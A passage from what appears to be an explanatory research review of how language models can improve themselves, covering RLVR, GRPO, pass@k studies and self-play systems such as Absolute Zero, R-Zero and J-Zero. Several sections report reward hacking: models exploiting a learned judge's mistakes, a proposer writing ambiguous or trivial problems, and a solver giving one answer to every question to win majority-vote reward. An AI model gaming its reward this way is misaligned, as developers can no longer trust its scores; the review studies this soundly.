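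One experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its previous value and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 32 cells and ran four steps of Rule 30, which produces very irregular patterns. They then trained small language models to predict the final row from the starting row with its first h cells hidden, where h was between 0 and 5.

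The program that generates this data only applies the rule four times and deletes a few cells. Predicting the result is harder, because the model must work out which of the 2^h possible settings of the h hidden cells fit the part of the final row revealed so far. With three hidden cells there are eight possibilities, and each new cell of the final row can rule some out.

The models learned to do this. Their loss settled at h bits per row, the lowest possible value, so with five hidden cells, a model was uncertain by only 5 bits about a row of 32. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as expected if the models had learned to test every possibility. Measured epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells. The models had therefore learned a method of inference that the program that generated the data did not use.

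This supports Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can be harder than writing. It also shows the argument's limits, because each additional hidden cell roughly doubled the work, and a model cannot always do that much.

The choice of computation matters too, because a developer can't expect every calculation to produce useful training data, however long it runs. In a larger test with 64 cells and 48 steps, models quickly learned everything about Rule 15, which gives simple repeating patterns, and made no progress with Rule 30. They kept improving on Rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, and its data had by far the most epiplexity of the three.

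Even rearranging data can help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess, with either the moves or the final board written first. Working out the moves from the final board is much harder than working out the board from the moves. The board-first models had a higher loss but extracted more structure. After further training on 50,000 examples, they matched the moves-first models on chess puzzles and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

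Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they prove that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its size. This lower bound is far below their estimates for real text. The evidence that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure comes mainly from experiments and from systems such as AlphaZero.

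### Conclusions and observations

Computation can reveal what follows from the facts a system already has, but some facts don't follow from those. For example, a perfect chess player can deduce the best move from the rules, but not who won yesterday's tournament. Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction between gaining access to the consequences of existing evidence and obtaining new evidence through observation or experiment.

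Most scientific work needs both reasoning about existing data and new observations. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, using existing measurements. But astronomers still had to observe starlight passing near the Sun to test another of the theory's predictions. A very capable AI might find many explanations for existing data that people have missed, and then have to wait for experiments to show which are true.

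The data-processing inequality therefore limits self-improvement, but a model can still learn many proofs, strategies, designs and explanations that its sources imply and no person has worked out. Nobody knows how much of what a superintelligence would need could be learned this way, and the theorem can't be used to estimate it.

### Why games are a favourable case

In Go and chess, everything worth knowing about good play follows from the rules. Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the board's symmetries. AlphaGo Zero uses the rules to calculate exactly what position follows each move and to determine who has won. A company that wants to know how customers will respond to a new product has no equally accurate simulator, and some skills can be learned only by doing the work in the real world.

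Games are also quick to repeat. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. The same number of day-long experiments would take more than 13,000 years of laboratory time, though many laboratories could share the work.

Self-play also always gives the program an opponent of equal strength, which improves whenever the program does. This helps because a beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. Language models need some other way to get problems of suitable difficulty.

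A wrong value estimate does limited damage in a game, because the final result eventually corrects it. In open-ended work, the judge may be another model that makes mistakes, and a system that searches harder for answers the judge rates highly may just find more of those mistakes. Zenil and colleagues point out that the judge may also need to improve as an AI takes on new kinds of work. AlphaGo Zero didn't need a better judge as it improved, because the same rule decides who wins a game of Go at every level of play.

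## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Some problems for language models have as clear a result as a game of Go. The answer to a sum is right or wrong, and a program passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems like these, using automatic checks to score its answers. It usually doesn't include a search like AlphaZero's. RLVR has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

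### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, describes an early success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as an ordinary base model. Its developers gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic but no worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it would discover.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against a set of tests, and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A separate reward encouraged the model to keep to the required format. Training then compared the solutions to the same question. If r_i is the reward for solution i, its advantage is

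A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The training program makes every token of a solution slightly more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. This algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and most of the later experiments also use it.

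Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions, and the model wrote about 16 solutions per question, or about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded these habits directly.

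The model thus became far better than the version that wrote its first training solutions, without imitating a stronger model. The extra information came from the questions, their correct answers and the tests. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge answers to these problems, because a model trained for long against such a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Why an unsolved problem teaches nothing

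If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward is 0, which is also the average, so every advantage is 0. The problem then has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems beyond a model's current ability are exactly the ones most likely to be useless in this way. A problem that the model always solves is equally useless. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures is

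1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model therefore learns most from problems it sometimes solves. If it never solves a problem, it can make progress on it only after training on other problems, or outside help, gives it some chance of success.

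### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers test for new abilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@16 is 15% and its pass@256 is 92%. A model that nearly always fails on its first attempt may therefore still solve the problem, given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer.

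A model's pass@k on a set of problems is the average of its pass@k on each problem. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt, and after training it might always solve 60 of them and never solve the other 40. Its pass@1 would rise from 1% to 60%, but its pass@256 would fall from 92% to 60%. The trained model would be much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but less useful to someone who can make 256 attempts and check them with a verifier.

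If RLVR only makes rare successes common, pass@1 should rise while pass@k hardly changes when k is large. If it creates new abilities, pass@k should rise even at large k. The distinction is never absolute, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability and would eventually write any proof by chance. The practical test is whether the base model could find a solution in an affordable number of attempts.

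### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models, mostly with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

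In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, another 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once after training. Its base model had solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain such results. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

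By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a method called distillation, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR may not match the open-ended progress of AlphaGo Zero because a language model has to start from what it learned from human writing. A Go program can start with random moves and still finish a game, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Attempts that stray far from what the model learned are mostly nonsense, so training discourages them, even though a new method might also stray far from it.

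Later studies have found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after a short period of RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studied 20 released models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters that could already reason at length before RLVR. Yang divided their improvement into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the earlier version had got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. A model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, so this measure can overcount new abilities, and the small gain is therefore strong evidence that these models gained little new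 ability. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

### How training can lose solutions

A fall in pass@256 means training has made some solutions harder to find. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to rare successes that training fails to reinforce in time. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92.3% of the time, so the problem usually contributes nothing to training. Training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model more confident in its usual approaches. The rare correct approach may then become so unlikely that it never appears.

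Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and found the loss mainly among problems that the base model solved in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because Zhou reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 overall.

A simple change to training prevented most of the damage. Before training on a problem, Zhou had the base model attempt it eight times. If every attempt failed, training ignored the rewards and kept the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. With this change, pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% after ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model, and pass@1 also improved. Zhou describes the method as preserving solutions the base model already has, since it does nothing to discover others.

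### Reliable steps and longer solutions

Making rare successes common can have a much larger effect on problems with many steps. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, of the time, which is 69 times as often.

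Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this in four invented systems of algebra, including one based on knitting instructions and another on turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with up to 12 billion parameters, only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight. The average success rate on these was 60%. But Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had already mastered.

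The number of attempts affects whether this counts as a new ability. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,024. The case for a new ability is stronger when problems are longer. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in more than one attempt in three. Nobody could make up that difference by sampling the weaker model more often. Greater reliability can therefore let a model solve long problems for the first time, provided it already has some chance of getting each step right.

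RLVR can also lead a model to combine steps into shortcuts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a game in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. One rule might turn *ae* into *c*, and another *bc* into *a*. The researchers had generated all the training data, so they knew exactly which steps the model had seen. On the hardest problems, a solution that used one rule at a time could not fit within the 256-token limit. During RLVR the model learned to combine rules, for instance by turning *bae* directly into *a*.

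The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The result also held for an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, in simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained version found valid short solutions that the original rarely found in 1,024.

Imitating only successful solutions worked less well than GRPO in the letter game. A solution can reach the right answer despite an invalid step, and a model that imitates the solution learns that step too. GRPO also trains on failed solutions, where invalid steps are more common, so on balance it makes invalid steps less likely.

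Other 2026 experiments found gains beyond the base model. In *PRISM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its success rate had been zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a different objective, and the model then solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved. *KARL* (2026) trained a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, to work as an agent. After three rounds of training, it did better with two attempts than the original had with sixteen. Sixteen is far fewer than the 128 to 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues typically allowed, so the original might have caught up with more attempts.

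### Help at the edge of a model's ability

A teacher can give a model its first successes on a problem. Cai and colleagues tried this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave each model up to 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit. The student had solved half of these only after many attempts and had not solved the rest. It learned from the solutions by imitation, then practised on a wider set of problems with RLVR.

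The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but could no longer solve about 38 others that the base versions had solved.

The limit of the models' ability therefore moved, but the teacher may have supplied the missing methods, as in distillation, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model could advance this way without a teacher. Some of the scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length, solved no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt. If a tight limit on answer length caused this, part of the gain may have come from finishing answers within the limit, as Yang found elsewhere.

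### A few decisions the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues located the improvement within individual solutions. They took a version of Qwen3-4B whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% after RLVR, and ran it alongside the base model to write a single solution. The base model chose most of the tokens, but wherever the two models preferred different ones, the solution used the trained model's choice.

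These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems on the first attempt, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Each replacement also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so a few of them can redirect a whole solution.

The trained model usually began with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Later word choices added more, many of them ordinary changes of wording and others that made the model stop to check its work. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places reduced pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit seems to depend on checking at the right moment. The researchers also tried sampling that favours solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability. On AIME, this did no better than choosing the most likely token every time, so the gain from training came from more than the kind of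 voting that helped the chess models.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that they have not shown that RLVR creates solutions the base model could never write. But the combination beat the trained model by a clear margin. The trained model may therefore have learned more useful decisions than its pass@256 suggests, because it also lost some of the variety that helps over many attempts.

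### What small models leave unknown

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and trained them fairly briefly. Yue and colleagues reported results for up to 450 steps in their main training experiment, and Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. In the letter game, shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 steps and overtook single rules only at about 12,500. Short experiments could miss abilities that appear this late.

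However, longer training does not guarantee new abilities. One of the models Yang examined, ProRL v2, comes from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning. On physics problems, at the token limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing its answers within that limit.

Leading developers train much larger models on more varied tasks and seldom release matching versions from before and after RLVR, so outsiders cannot measure how many attempts the earlier version would have needed. A larger base model might gain more from RLVR because it knows more steps that training can combine. But it might also already solve more of the test problems given enough attempts, leaving less room for pass@256 to rise. Which effect is stronger cannot be determined from results on small models.

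### When small gains compound

Recursive self-improvement can work without a large new ability in every round, as long as each round makes the next one possible. Suppose a single mistake ruins a solution, and the chance of a mistake at each step starts at 10% and halves with each round of training.

| Rounds of training | Mistakes per step | Success on 10-step problems | Longest problem solved about half the time |
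|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.6% | 94% | 111 steps |

The length of problem the model can handle doubles each round, so the gains compound. But the model keeps improving only while it makes mistakes that training can correct. If the developer supplies only ten-step problems, the model would succeed in all 16 attempts on 37% of the problems after four rounds and on 94% after eight, when almost all the training would teach it nothing. If the problems become harder too quickly, nearly every attempt fails and the model again learns nothing.

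To keep the gains compounding, a developer needs problems that get harder at about the same rate as the model improves, and a reliable way to check the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions depended on questions and answers that it did not have to produce. A model that could write suitable problems for itself might remove part of this limit. It would still need to succeed occasionally at the new steps those problems require, because practice cannot reinforce a step that never appears in the model's attempts.

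## Models that set and grade their own problems

If a model could write its own practice problems and grade its own solutions, its training could continue for as long as its developers could pay for computing. Researchers have built several such systems. Most improved for a few rounds and then got worse, because the problems stopped being useful or the grading became inaccurate.

### The gap between answering and checking

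Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from this difference. The model writes many answers, scores them itself and keeps only those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

The filter described earlier, which kept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, raised accuracy from 60% to 82%, a gap of 22 percentage points. A model that learns to imitate the answers the filter kept should improve by about that much. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the largest possible gain, here 40 points, which gives a relative gap of about 55%.

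They measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing used to train the model. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, presumably because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

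How much filtering helps also depends on the task. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than one percentage point, since recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Checking a finished sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, but this was still too hard for the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and filtering did not help them.

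Song and colleagues then repeated the process on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Given many attempts at a problem, the models also became less likely to solve it even once. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were settling on wrong answers to some problems.

To see how this stops progress, suppose the filter works as above on 80% of questions, but on the other 20% the model has a misconception, so the filter keeps 90% of the wrong answers and only 30% of the correct ones.

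| Rounds | Accuracy on questions it judges well | Accuracy on questions it misjudges | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% | 72% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% | 77% |
| 3 | 98% | 5% | 79% |

Overall accuracy can't exceed 80% without a better judge. The model also now gets a fifth of the questions wrong almost every time, though it used to get them right more often than not.

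### Learning to give the answer it already prefers

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of training "sharpening". Sharpening trains the model to give, for each question, the answer that the model itself scores highest.

The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Choosing the most probable answer resembles sampling at a low temperature, but temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with one word and divide equally among ten endings, while the other 40% begin with a different word and all end the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step then produces an answer with a probability of 6%, even though another has a probability of 40%. The model can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding the most probable one may require comparing a huge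 number of answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers often did better than picking the most likely token at each step. After training on the chosen answers, some of the models achieved much of this improvement without generating 50 answers each time.

"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" describes self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge", and says that it cannot create information the model lacks. The gains therefore run out once a model reliably gives the answer it rates highest, because more training on the same ratings won't change its answers.

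### Problems that a computer can check

New problems might keep the process going. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both proposes problems and solves them, and Python checks its work. To propose a problem, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. It then hides part of the problem, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

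Some of these problems are much easier to set than to solve. Running a program forwards takes a fraction of a second, but working out which input produced a given output can be very hard. A proposer can therefore set problems it could not solve itself, and Python supplies the correct answers.

The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If its average success rate on a problem is s, the proposer earns

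0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer earns a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in four, and nothing for an impossible one. Training improves the model as proposer and solver at the same time. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

They tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

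| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained with reinforcement learning on problems selected by people. Scores improved most in mathematics, although all the training problems were about programs. On tests resembling the training problems, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off, while the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps.

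Much of this gain probably came from abilities the models already had. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5 to 38.4 in mathematics, but the standard chatbot version, which had none of this training, scores 37.0. *Absolute Zero* shows that a model can improve without human-written problems at this stage of training. It is weaker evidence that problems a model sets itself take it further than human-written ones would.

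### Problems graded by a vote

Many questions have no program that can check the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used majority votes instead. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

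1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which eight agree earns 0.4. After a few training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The Solver then trains on these questions with the majority answer as the correct one, and the next round begins.

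The vote helps when wrong answers are scattered, as with the weak chess players. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by an average of 6.5 points on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the smaller OctoThinker-3B by 2.7. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 68.2% to 79.6%. It reached 80.8% when trained on problems with human-supplied answers.

The improvement lasted only a few rounds. The 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three and then declined sharply. In later experiments, the same model peaked at the second or fourth round.

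Other researchers have extended the proposer and solver design to new tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) trains models to reason over long texts. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a third model writes code that draws pictures, so the solver can practise on visual questions without an existing collection of images.

### Why the gains stop

One cause of the decline is that the vote becomes less accurate as the questions get harder. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reference, Huang, Yu and colleagues found that the majority answer was right for 79% of the questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. Wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were.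 The researchers suspect that a form of model collapse also contributed.

A solver can also learn to match the majority answer without solving the problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers. On two collections of problems, its best scores matched those from training on the true answers. On a third, harder collection, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps before its performance collapsed. Its reward jumped at the same time, because it had started giving nearly the same final answer to every question, and a model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward. Training on the true answers continued to improve the model past this point.

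The proposer can also earn rewards without helping the solver improve. The *R-Zero* reward depends on disagreement among the solver's answers, and an ambiguous question can produce as much disagreement as a hard one. In Go, by contrast, it is difficult to create a hard position without playing well. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) reran *R-Zero* for five rounds and found that the proposer settled into a narrow set of question templates between the first and second rounds. A standard measure of repeated wording failed to detect this because the questions were still worded differently. After the five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.4%, compared with 38.9% before this training.

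The problems a model sets can also become trivial. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer in *Absolute Zero* tended to write programs that just returned their input. They reproduced this kind of training on a small scale and estimated the problems' epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described earlier. It fluctuated from round to round instead of rising.

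Liu and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement would need three things that most systems lack: a proposer and judge that improve along with the solver, a model that grows or thinks for longer as the problems become more complex, and a way to seek outside information. Improving at one role does not always make a model better at another. In experiments by Dineen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter proposers became no better at solving problems after five rounds of learning to write them.

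### Forcing the proposer to vary its questions

Dineen and colleagues tried to make the problems less repetitive by blocking a random selection of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary, apart from those needed for formatting. The selection changed with every batch, so the proposer could not depend on a fixed set of phrases.

With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8%, 4.4 points higher than with ordinary *R-Zero*. The 4-billion-parameter solver gained only 1.0 point with 15% blocked, and lost 1.8 points with 25% blocked. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because several of the tests contain only a few dozen problems. On one of them, the 8-billion-parameter solver's score with ordinary *R-Zero* had a standard error of 7.7 points.

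### Training the judge as well

More varied problems do not help a solver once it has improved beyond what its judge can assess. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) therefore trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. The judge is a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so the method also works for essays, advice and other tasks without a single correct answer.

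In each round, the challenger learns to write requests on which the solver scores badly, and the solver learns to score well on them. The judge then trains on pairs of answers, y⁺ and y⁻, of which y⁺ should be better. If J is the judge's score and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, its loss is

−log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻))

which falls as the judge scores y⁺ further above y⁻.

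Chu and colleagues rank the two answers in each pair by how the system produced them, because letting the judge choose the better one would only reinforce its existing preferences. They rank the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. They also have the system break a request into parts, answer each part and combine the results, and they rank the combined answer above one written in a single attempt. This second comparison uses Christiano's idea of amplification to give the judge better answers than the solver usually produces.

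The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable tasks cover mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions, and the open-ended tasks cover everyday requests and creative writing. G-Zero is another recent method for open-ended tasks.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 | – |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | 2 |
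| *R-Zero* | 49.6 | 12.7 | 2 |
| *J-Zero* with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | not given |
| *J-Zero* | 54.4 | 20.8 | 10 |

*J-Zero* was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. A version with a fixed judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, which is good evidence that the fixed judge was limiting further improvement. But that version still made more than four fifths of the full version's gain on checkable tasks, so training the judge mattered mainly for open-ended tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved, by 7.9 points on checkable tasks and 10.2 on open-ended ones.

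The ranking rules were not always reliable. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to compare the answers in each pair. Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer to the single attempt in only 21% of cases in the first round, and in fewer than half until the fourth, so most of the comparisons of this kind that the judge learned from in the first three rounds were wrong. In later rounds, the solver could handle the separate parts well, and Claude preferred the combined answer in 70% to 80% of cases.

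### Measuring when a round adds nothing new

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues looked for a sign that training is about to stop helping. They ran *R-Zero* on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the last. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell by almost half.

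To predict the decline, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round and measure how well it predicts those from the next. The increase in its average loss is what they call learnable information gain. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, and P and P′ are the distributions of text in the earlier and later rounds, the gain equals

C = KL(P′‖P) + H(P′) − H(P)

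The first term measures how far the text has moved, and the others measure the change in its variety. If the new round resembles the previous one, C is close to zero.

In the 15-round run, C reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods that Wang, Li and colleagues tested, C fell below a warning level one to four rounds before the peak. They then used C to give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers, and stopped training when C stayed low for two rounds in a row. With both changes, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for ordinary *R-Zero*. Stopping at the right time contributed more to the improvement than the reweighting did.

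A low value of C is a warning, but a high value does not prove that the model is learning anything worthwhile, because random characters would also score highly. Developers can use the method to decide when to stop, but it does not fix the problem that makes stopping necessary. When Wang, Li and colleagues added outside problems that resembled the model's failures, its average rose by another 2.1 points.

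### Small models and generous tests

The models in these proposer and solver experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the runs were short. The solver trains for 150 steps over ten rounds of *J-Zero*, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Larger models might sustain the process for longer, since they judge answers better and declined later in the *R-Zero* experiments. But in the experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap closed as quickly for large models as for small ones, so size alone may not be enough.

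Some of the benchmark gains may also come from better formatting. Most of the experiments began with base models, which have not learned to answer requests in the expected format. Song and colleagues found that two of their models improved by more than the generation-verification gap in the first round because they had learned to put the final answer in the place the test checked. In the *J-Zero* experiments, other language models graded the open-ended tasks, and they may favor the same style as the judge. When Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, it gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. This model is also smaller and from a different family, so format may not explain the whole difference.

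A judge that keeps learning needs something to keep it accurate. Chu and colleagues began with a reward model that another team had already trained on preference data, so the complete system did not start from zero data. Over ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on an independent test rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest comparisons, so it had not drifted from outside standards. However, that test has known answers, and no such test would exist for work beyond human ability. Breaking a task into parts can expose a careless mistake, but if the solver relies on the same false claim in every part, the combined answer will contain it too, and the judge will learn to reward it.

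## Mathematical proofs beyond the human record

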